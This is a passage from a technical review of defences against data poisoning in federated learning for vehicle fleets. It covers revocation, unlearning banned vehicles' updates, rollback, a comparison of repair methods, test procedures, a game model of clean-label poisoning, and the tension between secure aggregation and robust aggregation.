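$$g(x) = (x-\lambda_1)(x-\lambda_2)\cdots \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(x) = g(x)\,S + m(x)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the revoked partial keys, $S$ is the secret needed for the new group key and $m(x)$ is a mask. (The original has a second variable, which is the same for all vehicles in a given update.) A vehicle with key $\lambda$ recovers the secret by computing $(p(\lambda) - m(\lambda))/g(\lambda)$. Suppose 3 and 7 are revoked and $S$ is 6. A vehicle with key 5 gets $-24/-4 = 6$, while the vehicle with key 3 gets zero divided by zero.

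As printed, the scheme publishes the formula for the mask among the system parameters, so the revoked vehicle could use 5 in the calculation instead of its own key and recover the secret too. To close this gap, the formula would have to stay private, and each vehicle would receive only the mask value for its own key.

李 and colleagues report that updating the group key took about 100 milliseconds in simulation, whether 50 or 500 vehicles joined at once, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. Deciding how much to revoke is harder. If the same certificates also authenticate a car's safety messages, revoking them all would stop its warnings from reaching other drivers. After a false alarm, this could do more harm than the suspected poisoning, so an operator may prefer to bar the vehicle only from training. FedTrident also has no way to reinstate a vehicle that the server blacklisted by mistake.

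All of this is harder in distributed federated learning because no server keeps the ratings. Each vehicle would have to judge its neighbours from a few encounters, and it would lose even that record if a neighbour changed its pseudonym between encounters.

### Subtracting a banned vehicle's updates

Banning a malicious vehicle stops it from poisoning the model further, but the updates that the filter accepted before the ban still affect the parameters. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data or participants from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

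FedTrident uses a simple form of it. For each vehicle $a$, the server keeps a running total of the changes $\Delta_a^t$ that it accepted in rounds $t$. When it bans the vehicle, it computes

$$w' = w - \frac{1}{M_a}\sum_t \Delta_a^t$$

where $M_a$ is the average number of accepted vehicles in those rounds. The division is needed because each change entered the model as one part of an average.

Suppose three updates from a malicious vehicle passed the filter, changing one parameter by −0.5, −0.4 and −0.3 in rounds with 16, 14 and 15 accepted vehicles. The changes total −1.2 and the average number of vehicles is 15, so the server raises the parameter by 0.080. Calculating each round separately gives 0.0798, so using the average makes little difference to the result. It also lets the server store running totals instead of every update, which takes much less space. Liu and Papadimitratos list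 ResNet-18 at 42.65 MB with 32-bit parameters, twice the 21.32 MB used in the earlier traffic estimates. At that size, 100 running totals take up 4.3 GB, while all 1,200 updates from a 60-round run would take up 51.2 GB.

The repair matters only for attackers that the filter missed at least once, because an attacker that it caught every time has a total of zero, which leaves the server nothing to subtract.

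The larger approximation is that the subtraction leaves in place the attack's effect on honest vehicles' updates. After a poisoned round, these vehicles start from a poisoned model, so their updates differ from those they would otherwise have sent. Liu and Papadimitratos include a correction for this effect in the full formula but drop it from the simplified one, arguing that it is smaller when the server bans the attacker early.

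In a small example, nine honest vehicles and one attacker train a single parameter that starts at 0. The honest vehicles' data fit a value of 1 and the attacker's data fit −1. Each vehicle's training moves the parameter halfway to the value that fits its data. In round 1, the honest vehicles send +0.5 and the attacker sends −0.5, so the average is 0.40 instead of 0.50. The attacker sends nothing after that. The repair adds 0.05 to cancel the attacker's −0.05 share of the average.

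| Repair after round | Before the repair | After the repair | If the attacker had never joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.925 | 0.975 | 0.938 |

An immediate repair removes only half of the damage, because it subtracts the attacker's change but still divides the sum of the honest vehicles' changes by ten instead of nine. By round 4, the honest vehicles have corrected most of the error, so subtracting the attacker's change moves the parameter further from the right value. For a backdoor, subtracting the change later is still correct if no honest image contains the trigger, because honest training does not undo the attacker's change.

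In FedTrident's ablation with ResNet-18 on the friction task, the repair raised source recall for water from 75.0% to 88.0%, far above the 72.3% of an unattacked model. Overcorrection may explain why the repaired model exceeded the unattacked one. The attackers had pushed the model away from "water", so subtracting too much would push it towards "water".

Two details of the printed algorithm also affect the size of the correction. The algorithm divides by the number of vehicles picked for the round rather than the number accepted, which makes the repair too weak. With 20 picked and 14 accepted, it removes only 70% of the attacker's contribution. The algorithm also adds updates to the running totals before the server checks the new model. If the check fails and the server discards the round, a later repair would be too strong because it would subtract changes that never entered the model.

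Subtracting a banned car's earlier updates also makes a mistaken ban more harmful. If the server bans an honest car from a snowy region, the model loses what it learned from those updates as well.

### Retraining, checkpoints and faster repairs

Retraining from scratch without the banned vehicles removes all of their influence, including their effect on other vehicles' updates. With ResNet-18 at 42.65 MB and 20 vehicles per round, a second run of 60 rounds would move another 102 GB between the server and the fleet, counting downloads and uploads. Some vehicles may also no longer be available or may have deleted their images. Any attackers the server has missed will poison the second run too.

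The server can also go back to a saved checkpoint and repeat only the rounds after it, which requires less retraining if the attack began late. This removes the attack completely if the checkpoint predates the first poisoned update that the filter accepted. Storing sixty copies of ResNet-18 takes 2.6 GB. If malware took over a car in round 40, the server could return to the model from round 39, although it may not know when the takeover happened. If attackers took part from the first round, the only clean checkpoint is the untrained model, so the server has to retrain from scratch.

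In plain split learning, restoring a checkpoint is more suitable than subtracting a malicious vehicle's updates, because each vehicle builds directly on the previous one's changes. SafeSplit checks the model after every turn, which limits how much training is lost in a rollback.

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares retraining with four faster repairs. Twenty clients trained a classifier of handwritten digits for 200 rounds, and the server then removed the six malicious clients. FedRecover uses stored updates to estimate what the remaining clients would have sent in a run without the malicious clients. FedEraser has the remaining clients train again briefly and uses the sizes of their old updates to scale the new ones. Crab is a version of FedEraser that uses only selected rounds and clients. The paper introduces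 the fourth method, FAUN. The times in the table are for the backdoor attack.

| Repair | Rounds | Time | Backdoor accuracy | Ordinary accuracy after the backdoor attack | Accuracy after an untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99.8% | 97.8% | 70.4% |
| Retraining | 200 | 406 s | 0.3% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| FedRecover | 200 | 744 s | 0.5% | 90.4% | 92.7% |
| FedEraser | 200 | 490 s | 1.1% | 91.8% | 95.3% |
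| Crab | 200 | 338 s | 0.8% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| FAUN | 50 | 124 s | 0.5% | 97.3% | 96.3% |

FedRecover and FedEraser were slower than retraining and gave a less accurate model. Total time may understate the benefit of FedRecover, which shifts work from the clients to the server. This could matter for cars with weak processors or patchy connections. The table has no result for retraining that stops after 50 rounds, which might already have come close to full accuracy on a task as easy as recognizing digits. The comparison therefore does not show how much of FAUN's advantage comes from its method.

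FAUN needs only each attacker's last ten updates and a small set of clean examples. The server averages the updates and adds a small change, chosen with the clean examples, that is meant to represent the attack at its most harmful. It subtracts the result from the model for up to ten rounds while the honest clients keep training, and then lets them continue alone. The printed formulas do not fit this purpose well, because under them the server looks for the change that gives the subtracted model the highest loss on the clean examples and then moves the model in that direction. Engineers should check the signs in the formulas before reusing the method.

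FAUN cut backdoor accuracy from 88.2% to 1.3% on ResNet-18 with everyday photographs. Zhao and colleagues did not test it against label flipping, the main threat to the road-surface classifier.

Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) did test it, along with backdoors, in *FedUP*. Their server needs only the models from the last round before the repair. It compares the honest clients' models with the malicious clients' and, in selected layers, zeroes the large weights that differ most between the two groups. A few more rounds of honest training then restore accuracy. Romandini and colleagues report that accuracy on the malicious data fell to the level of a model retrained from scratch. Because the method uses only the last round's models, an attacker who behaved honestly in that round might leave little for the server to find.

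Storing less also protects privacy. Romandini and colleagues warn that someone who breaks into a server with a full archive of updates could reconstruct clients' private data from it. FedTrident's running totals reveal less than separate updates would, but they still accumulate over the whole run.

Attackers can also exploit the repair. Romandini and colleagues describe attackers who trigger unlearning repeatedly so that training never settles, and they limit how often the server can run a repair. They also describe attackers who use unlearning to make the model forget something useful. Under FedTrident, a car could send good updates trained on images of a rare surface for many rounds, then flip labels openly until the server bans it. The server would then subtract the good updates along with any bad ones. To prevent this loss, the server could test the repaired model on every road class,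 including rare ones, and keep the old version if the repaired one is much worse on any class.

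## Testing a defence before a fleet relies on it

Most of the defences described so far have been tested only by their designers, and each team chose its own conditions. An operator needs a fixed procedure. The one below starts with tests that need no attacker, because they are the easiest way to reject a bad defence. Each test needs a pass mark set in advance and several runs with different random seeds. Supposedly identical settings gave noticeably different results in the FedTrident experiments, so a single run isn't enough to confirm a difference of a few points.

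### Cost with no attack

The operator trains the model twice without attackers, once with plain averaging and once with the defence, and compares recall for every class. The defence fails if it lowers recall for any class by more than the pass mark allows.

A defence can greatly reduce accuracy even when there is no attack. In *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, Mia and Amini (2025) trained a traffic-light classifier on 20 simulated vehicles with unevenly distributed images and compared 14 ways of combining the updates. With no attack, plain averaging reached 99.74% accuracy, while FoolsGold and CONTRA, which both penalise similar updates, reached 51.20%.

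Three scores recur among the failed runs in their results: 51.20%, 45.88% and 2.92%. They add up to exactly 100%, so they are probably the shares of the three light colours in the test set. A model with one of these scores would be giving the same answer for every image. FoolsGold was the best of the general rules on road surfaces, so even a result from another transport task is a poor substitute for this test.

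The operator must also confirm that each test attack harms an undefended model. When five of the 20 vehicles flipped labels, plain averaging still reached 99.65% accuracy, which left little for a defence to improve. Of the seven poisoning attacks, only the one that combined a backdoor with enlarged updates did serious visible harm to plain averaging. Overall accuracy may also have hidden some damage. If the rarest colour makes up 2.92% of the images, a model that misread every light of that colour could still be 97% accurate.

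### Honest vehicles excluded by mistake

In the same runs, and again under attack, the tester counts how many honest updates the server rejects and how many honest vehicles it bans. The defence also fails if either rate is much higher in one region or kind of weather than elsewhere, because a low average can hide the loss of one kind of data. For example, if two of 70 honest vehicles supply all the snow images and the server bans both, the rate of wrongful bans is only 2.9%, but the model has lost its snow data.

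A small test can't show that a defence rarely bans honest vehicles. If the server bans none of 70 honest vehicles, the true rate of wrongful bans could still be as high as about 4% (at 95% confidence), or about 4,000 in a fleet of 100,000 honest vehicles.

The tester should report these errors round by round. Rieger and colleagues found that the gap between SafeSplit's scores for honest and malicious clients shrinks as the model converges, and they recommend stopping training at that point. An operator that keeps updating a model for years can't follow this advice, so the errors in late rounds matter most.

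### Rising shares of malicious vehicles

Next, the tester raises the malicious share in steps until the defence breaks. Failure appears as a sharp rise in attack success, and the share at which it happens is the result to report. However, the share in the fleet differs from the share in a given round. If 30 of 100 vehicles are malicious and the server draws 20 at random, the chance of drawing exactly $k$ malicious vehicles is

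$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{30}{k}\binom{70}{20-k}}{\binom{100}{20}}$$

Summing this over $k$ from 11 to 20 gives the probability $p$ of a malicious majority in one round. The probability of at least one such round in 60 is $1 - (1-p)^{60}$, provided the server excludes nobody during those rounds. The table gives both probabilities for several cases.

| Malicious vehicles | Drawn per round | Rounds with a malicious majority | At least one such round in 60 |
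|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 20 | 0.008% | 0.5% |
| 30 of 100 | 20 | 0.85% | 40% |
| 40 of 100 | 20 | 10.2% | over 99% |
| 30 of 100 | 40 | 0.008% | 0.5% |
| 30,000 of 100,000 | 20 | 1.7% | 65% |

Drawing 40 vehicles instead of 20 almost removes the problem but doubles the traffic per round. The last row shows that a simulation with 100 vehicles understates the risk for a large fleet, because in a small fleet each attacker the server draws leaves noticeably fewer attackers for the remaining places.

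When 11 of the 20 vehicles in a round are attackers, methods that rely on the majority favour the attackers. If the attackers send similar values for a parameter, the median lies among those values, and Krum is likely to adopt an attacker's model. The trimmed mean can fail even when attackers are a minority. An operator who expects 30% attackers might drop the six highest and six lowest values for each parameter, but the server selects more than six attackers in 38% of rounds.

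FedTrident discards the denser of two groups regardless of their sizes, so it may survive a round with a malicious majority if the attackers still form the denser group. This may help explain why it remained stable with 40% malicious vehicles, even though one round in ten would have a malicious majority until exclusion began. Testers should force one such round early in training and another late, rather than wait for them to occur by chance, to measure how far recall falls and how many rounds it takes to recover.

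*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, the August 2026 design that lists its assumption of an honest majority as its residual risk, relies on Krum and the median. It recommends watching for changes in detection accuracy across the whole fleet in case attackers exceed the tolerated share. It also warns that if each region trains separately, attackers spread over several regions could stay below the detection threshold in each one and still damage the overall model. Attackers concentrated in one region are also a danger. In a fleet of 10,000 cars, 600 malicious ones are 6%, but they would be a majority if they were all in a region of 1,000 cars. The tester should try both spread-out and concentrated attackers.

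### More uneven data

As the data differ more between vehicles, a failing defence rejects more honest vehicles or lowers the model's recall for conditions that few vehicles encounter, though overall accuracy may hardly change. Every setting also needs a run without attackers, because uneven data lower accuracy on their own.

Published tests cover only moderately uneven data. Liu and Papadimitratos did not set the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ below 1. In SafeSplit's hardest setting, each client drew 60% of its images from all classes and the rest from one main class. With the defence, backdoor accuracy stayed at zero and ordinary accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 59.5% under attack without it.

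A tester could continue to $\alpha = 0.1$, where most of a vehicle's images usually come from one class, and then give all the snow images to three vehicles. The second arrangement is more like a fleet where only a few cars drive in the mountains.

### Changing attack goals

Attackers may switch to a different false label during training, and a defence that has adapted to the first label then loses recall. Liu and Papadimitratos tested a switch after ten rounds on all three road tasks. The table gives source recall for EfficientNet-B1 in per cent, first with a fixed false label and then with a changing one.

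| Task | DEFEND | FedTrident |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 80.4 → 69.6 | 84.4 → 78.9 |
| Material | 83.0 → 75.1 | 84.2 → 84.2 |
| Unevenness | 79.1 → 63.4 | 80.8 → 81.7 |

DEFEND lost between 8 and 16 points, while FedTrident lost recall only on friction. FedTrident probably benefits from identifying the attacked classes again in every round. But these attackers followed a fixed schedule and did not respond to the server's actions. The tests show that FedTrident copes with a change of target, but not how it would perform against an attacker who had studied its rules.

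### Attackers who know the defence

An operator can't count on keeping a published defence secret. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that each kind of filter relies on an assumption about what malicious updates look like, and that modern attacks produce plausible updates that still bias the result. In a fair test, the attackers should therefore know the defence's rules. If they are much more successful than uninformed attackers, the defence depends on secrecy.

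Rieger and colleagues ran such tests on SafeSplit using CIFAR-10. Their attackers adjusted their training to look normal to the defence, and in some tests they also knew the server's current layers, which a real client would not see. Backdoor accuracy stayed at 0% throughout. In one group of tests, the same attacks succeeded 51% to 62% of the time without a defence, so SafeSplit was blocking attacks that would otherwise have worked. Another strategy failed even without a defence, so it provides no evidence about SafeSplit.

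Rieger and colleagues explain that an attacker has to trade off staying hidden against planting the backdoor. This is a plausible reason for the result, but they designed both the attacks and the defence. SafeSplit also did much worse against uninformed attackers when Dou and colleagues reran it, so operators can't assume that it stops informed ones. A team independent of the defence's developers should design the attack and have time to try several approaches.

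### The clean-label game

Attacking and defending both have downsides, so either side may choose not to act. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, from October 2026, models this choice for vehicles that jointly train a detector of malicious safety messages.

The attacker has a fixed number of compromised vehicles and chooses whether to poison their data. To do so, the attacker alters a tenth of the benign training messages to resemble extreme malicious ones but keeps the label "benign", so the detector learns to accept such messages. The defender chooses whether to clean the data before training. Cleaning looks for messages labelled benign whose contents fit the malicious class better. It relabels the most suspicious ones and may discard others.

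Let $r_A$ be the attack's success rate without the defence and $r_D$ its success rate with it. Attacking costs $c_A$ and defending costs $c_D$. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | $-r_D - c_D$, $\; r_D - c_A$ | $-c_D$, $\; 0$ |
| Don't defend | $-r_A$, $\; r_A - c_A$ | $0$, $\; 0$ |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose, for illustration, that the attack succeeds 80% of the time without the defence and 20% with it. The defence then prevents 0.6 of success, and the costs determine the outcome:

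- If attacking costs more than 0.8, nobody attacks and nobody defends.
- If attacking costs less than 0.8 and defending more than 0.6, the attacker attacks and the defender accepts the damage.
- If attacking costs less than 0.2 and defending less than 0.6, the attacker attacks and the defender defends.
- If attacking costs between 0.2 and 0.8 and defending less than 0.6, no fixed pair of choices is stable.

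In the last case, a permanent defence would keep the attacker away, the defender would then save money by switching it off, and the attacker would return. The equilibrium is for both to choose at random, with probabilities

$$p_{\text{attack}} = \frac{c_D}{r_A - r_D} \qquad p_{\text{defend}} = \frac{r_A - c_A}{r_A - r_D}$$

If attacking costs 0.5 and defending 0.15, the attacker attacks a quarter of the time and the defender defends half of the time. Within this range, raising the attacker's cost lets the defender defend less often but doesn't make attacks rarer, because the formula for the attack rate doesn't include that cost. Attacks become rarer if the defender's cost falls or the defence becomes more effective.

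The experiments used simulated vehicle messages from the VeReMi extension. As the number of compromised vehicles grew, attack success rose without the defence but stayed low with it. Accuracy on unaltered messages hardly changed in either case. More compromised vehicles also widened the range of costs at which attacking and defending were worthwhile.

In the paper's equations, the defence turns some constant attacks into occasional ones, but it can't enlarge the region where nobody ever attacks, because that region depends only on $r_A$. The paper nevertheless concludes that the defence moves the equilibrium towards no attack.

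The model also puts attack success and costs on one scale, although a missed warning could matter far more than the computation needed to prevent it. It fixes the number of compromised vehicles, which a real attacker would choose, and assumes that the cleaning step runs on every vehicle, even one whose software the attacker controls. An operator would learn more from measuring $r_A$ and $r_D$ with different numbers of compromised vehicles than from the equilibrium probabilities.

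### Dropped connections

The tester disconnects vehicles at random points and raises the dropout rate in steps. A failing defence may stall, treat late vehicles as malicious, or let attacks succeed more often as the dropout rate rises. At least one version of the test should disconnect only honest vehicles.

Suppose again that 30 of 100 vehicles are malicious and the server draws 20. If each honest vehicle has a 30% chance of dropping out before sending its update and all the attackers stay, the share of rounds with a malicious majority rises from 0.85% to about 11.5%.

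In *SecureAFL* (2026), the server processes each vehicle's update as it arrives, without waiting for the others. It estimates what the other vehicles would have sent and combines those estimates with the new update using a robust rule such as the median. If the new update looks malicious, the server uses only the estimates. This keeps training going, but the tester should check how accurate the estimates are when conditions change suddenly, such as on the first day of snow.

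### Running time on vehicle hardware

Vehicles must finish their training, and any checks they run themselves, before they park or lose their connection. Otherwise, the slowest vehicles drop out in every round, and the model misses the data that only they collected.

Liu and Papadimitratos timed their networks on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer suited to vehicles. ResNet-18 took 9.93 milliseconds to classify an image, compared with 2.18 milliseconds on the data-centre processor used for their simulations. These times do not include training or the defence. Training on an image takes roughly three times as much computation as classifying it, so three passes over 588 images, a vehicle's average share in a fleet of 100, would take up to about 53 seconds. That is acceptable if the vehicle can train while parked. If it must train while driving, the tester should measure training with the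 driver-assistance software running and fail any defence that slows that software.

Server time also matters when vehicles have to wait for it. SafeSplit runs its check between one vehicle's turn and the next, and Rieger and colleagues timed the check on a server with 64 processor cores. They did not use parallel processing, so a faster version is likely, but a roadside unit would have much weaker hardware.

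### Hiding updates from a server that must inspect them

A vehicle's updates can reveal information about its images. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of all updates. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes a common method in which each pair of clients agrees on a random number, then one client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it.

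| Vehicle | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | +3 − 2 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.1 | −3 + 6 | 3.1 |
| C, malicious | 5.0 | +2 − 6 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 5.2 | 0 | 5.2 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct sum, but the malicious vehicle now seems to have sent the smallest value. The median of the masked values is meaningless, and FedTrident could not compare the output neurons. *Giskard* (2026) describes robustness and privacy as fundamentally in tension, because robust rules compare the individual contributions that privacy methods hide.

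If vehicle C drops out after the others have sent their values, the server gets 4.2 instead of 0.2. The original protocol can handle dropouts, but it assumes a synchronous network, where messages arrive within a known time, and moving vehicles can't guarantee that.

One solution is to run the robust rule on data that the server can't read. This is slow because the median and the trimmed mean require sorting encrypted values. Mia and Amini tested FLTrust, which gives more weight to updates resembling the server's own. They used multiparty computation, in which several computers calculate jointly on data that none of them can read alone. Fifty rounds took 13.99 hours, compared with 4.05 hours for plain averaging under the same protection, and needed 14 times as many messages. They chose FLTrust because earlier work had found it the best suited to multiparty computation, so other rules may take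 longer and need more messages.

Other researchers reveal limited information instead of the full update. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) summarises two such attempts. PEAR computes how similar encrypted updates are and weights them accordingly. FedGT adapts group testing, in which a laboratory pools blood samples to run fewer tests. Suppose nine vehicles are assigned to a three-by-three grid, and the server sees only the sum of the updates in each row and column. If one vehicle is malicious, one row and one column give a bad model, and the attacker is where they cross. If two attackers are in different rows and columns, the bad rows and columns cross at four places, so two honest vehicles also come under suspicion.

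*RAIN* (2026) points out that defences based on reputation stop working once updates are anonymous, so anonymity would disable FedTrident's ratings. RAIN uses two servers and avoids comparing the geometry of the updates. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) combines existing robust rules with a form of coded computing that protects privacy.

All of these schemes leave open whether the server applies the rule honestly. According to *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), designs that combine privacy and robustness rarely consider a server that manipulates the result. The paper's protocol lets others verify how the server selected and combined the updates, but it assumes that the server receives them unencrypted.

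For road-surface classifiers, a partial compromise might be to mask every layer except the output layer, which is all that FedTrident's filter needs. But the output layer can reveal which road conditions a vehicle has encountered, and the server could no longer inspect the masked layers for other attacks. The server would also need proof that both parts came from the same training run. SafeSplit avoids some of the conflict between masking and inspection because it examines only layers that the server already holds, although the server still receives each vehicle's activations.

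Whatever the design, the operator should repeat the earlier tests with the privacy protection switched on, because the original results don't apply to a server that can't read every update.

### How far simulations stand in for a fleet

CIFAR-10 is useful for finding weak defences quickly because it is small and many teams use it. The disagreement over SafeSplit came to light partly because two teams had tested on the same images. A defence that fails on CIFAR-10 against a simple attack is a poor candidate for a vehicle. Success on it is weak evidence that a defence will work on the road, because small pictures of animals and objects don't capture weather, routes or several cars encountering the same conditions at the same time.

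The road-surface images are much closer to the task, but the fleet is still artificial. The simulated vehicles draw their images from one pool, so they differ mainly in their mix of classes. Real cars also have different cameras, some with dirty lenses, and drive on road surfaces that vary by region. These differences would make updates from honest cars more varied and harder to tell from poisoned ones.

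Honest drivers also make labelling mistakes. A driver who regularly labels standing water as a wet road produces an update much like an attacker's. A tester can simulate this by changing a few per cent of some honest vehicles' labels to neighbouring classes, and then check whether the server bans those vehicles.

Simulations are therefore good enough for rejecting defences and comparing them under identical attacks, but not for setting the thresholds at which a server bans a car or predicting how many honest cars it would ban. For those tasks, an operator needs recordings that keep each vehicle's images together and in chronological order. The next step is a trial on real vehicles in which the server logs which cars it would ban without banning any, while the tester adds simulated attackers to a separate copy of the training run.
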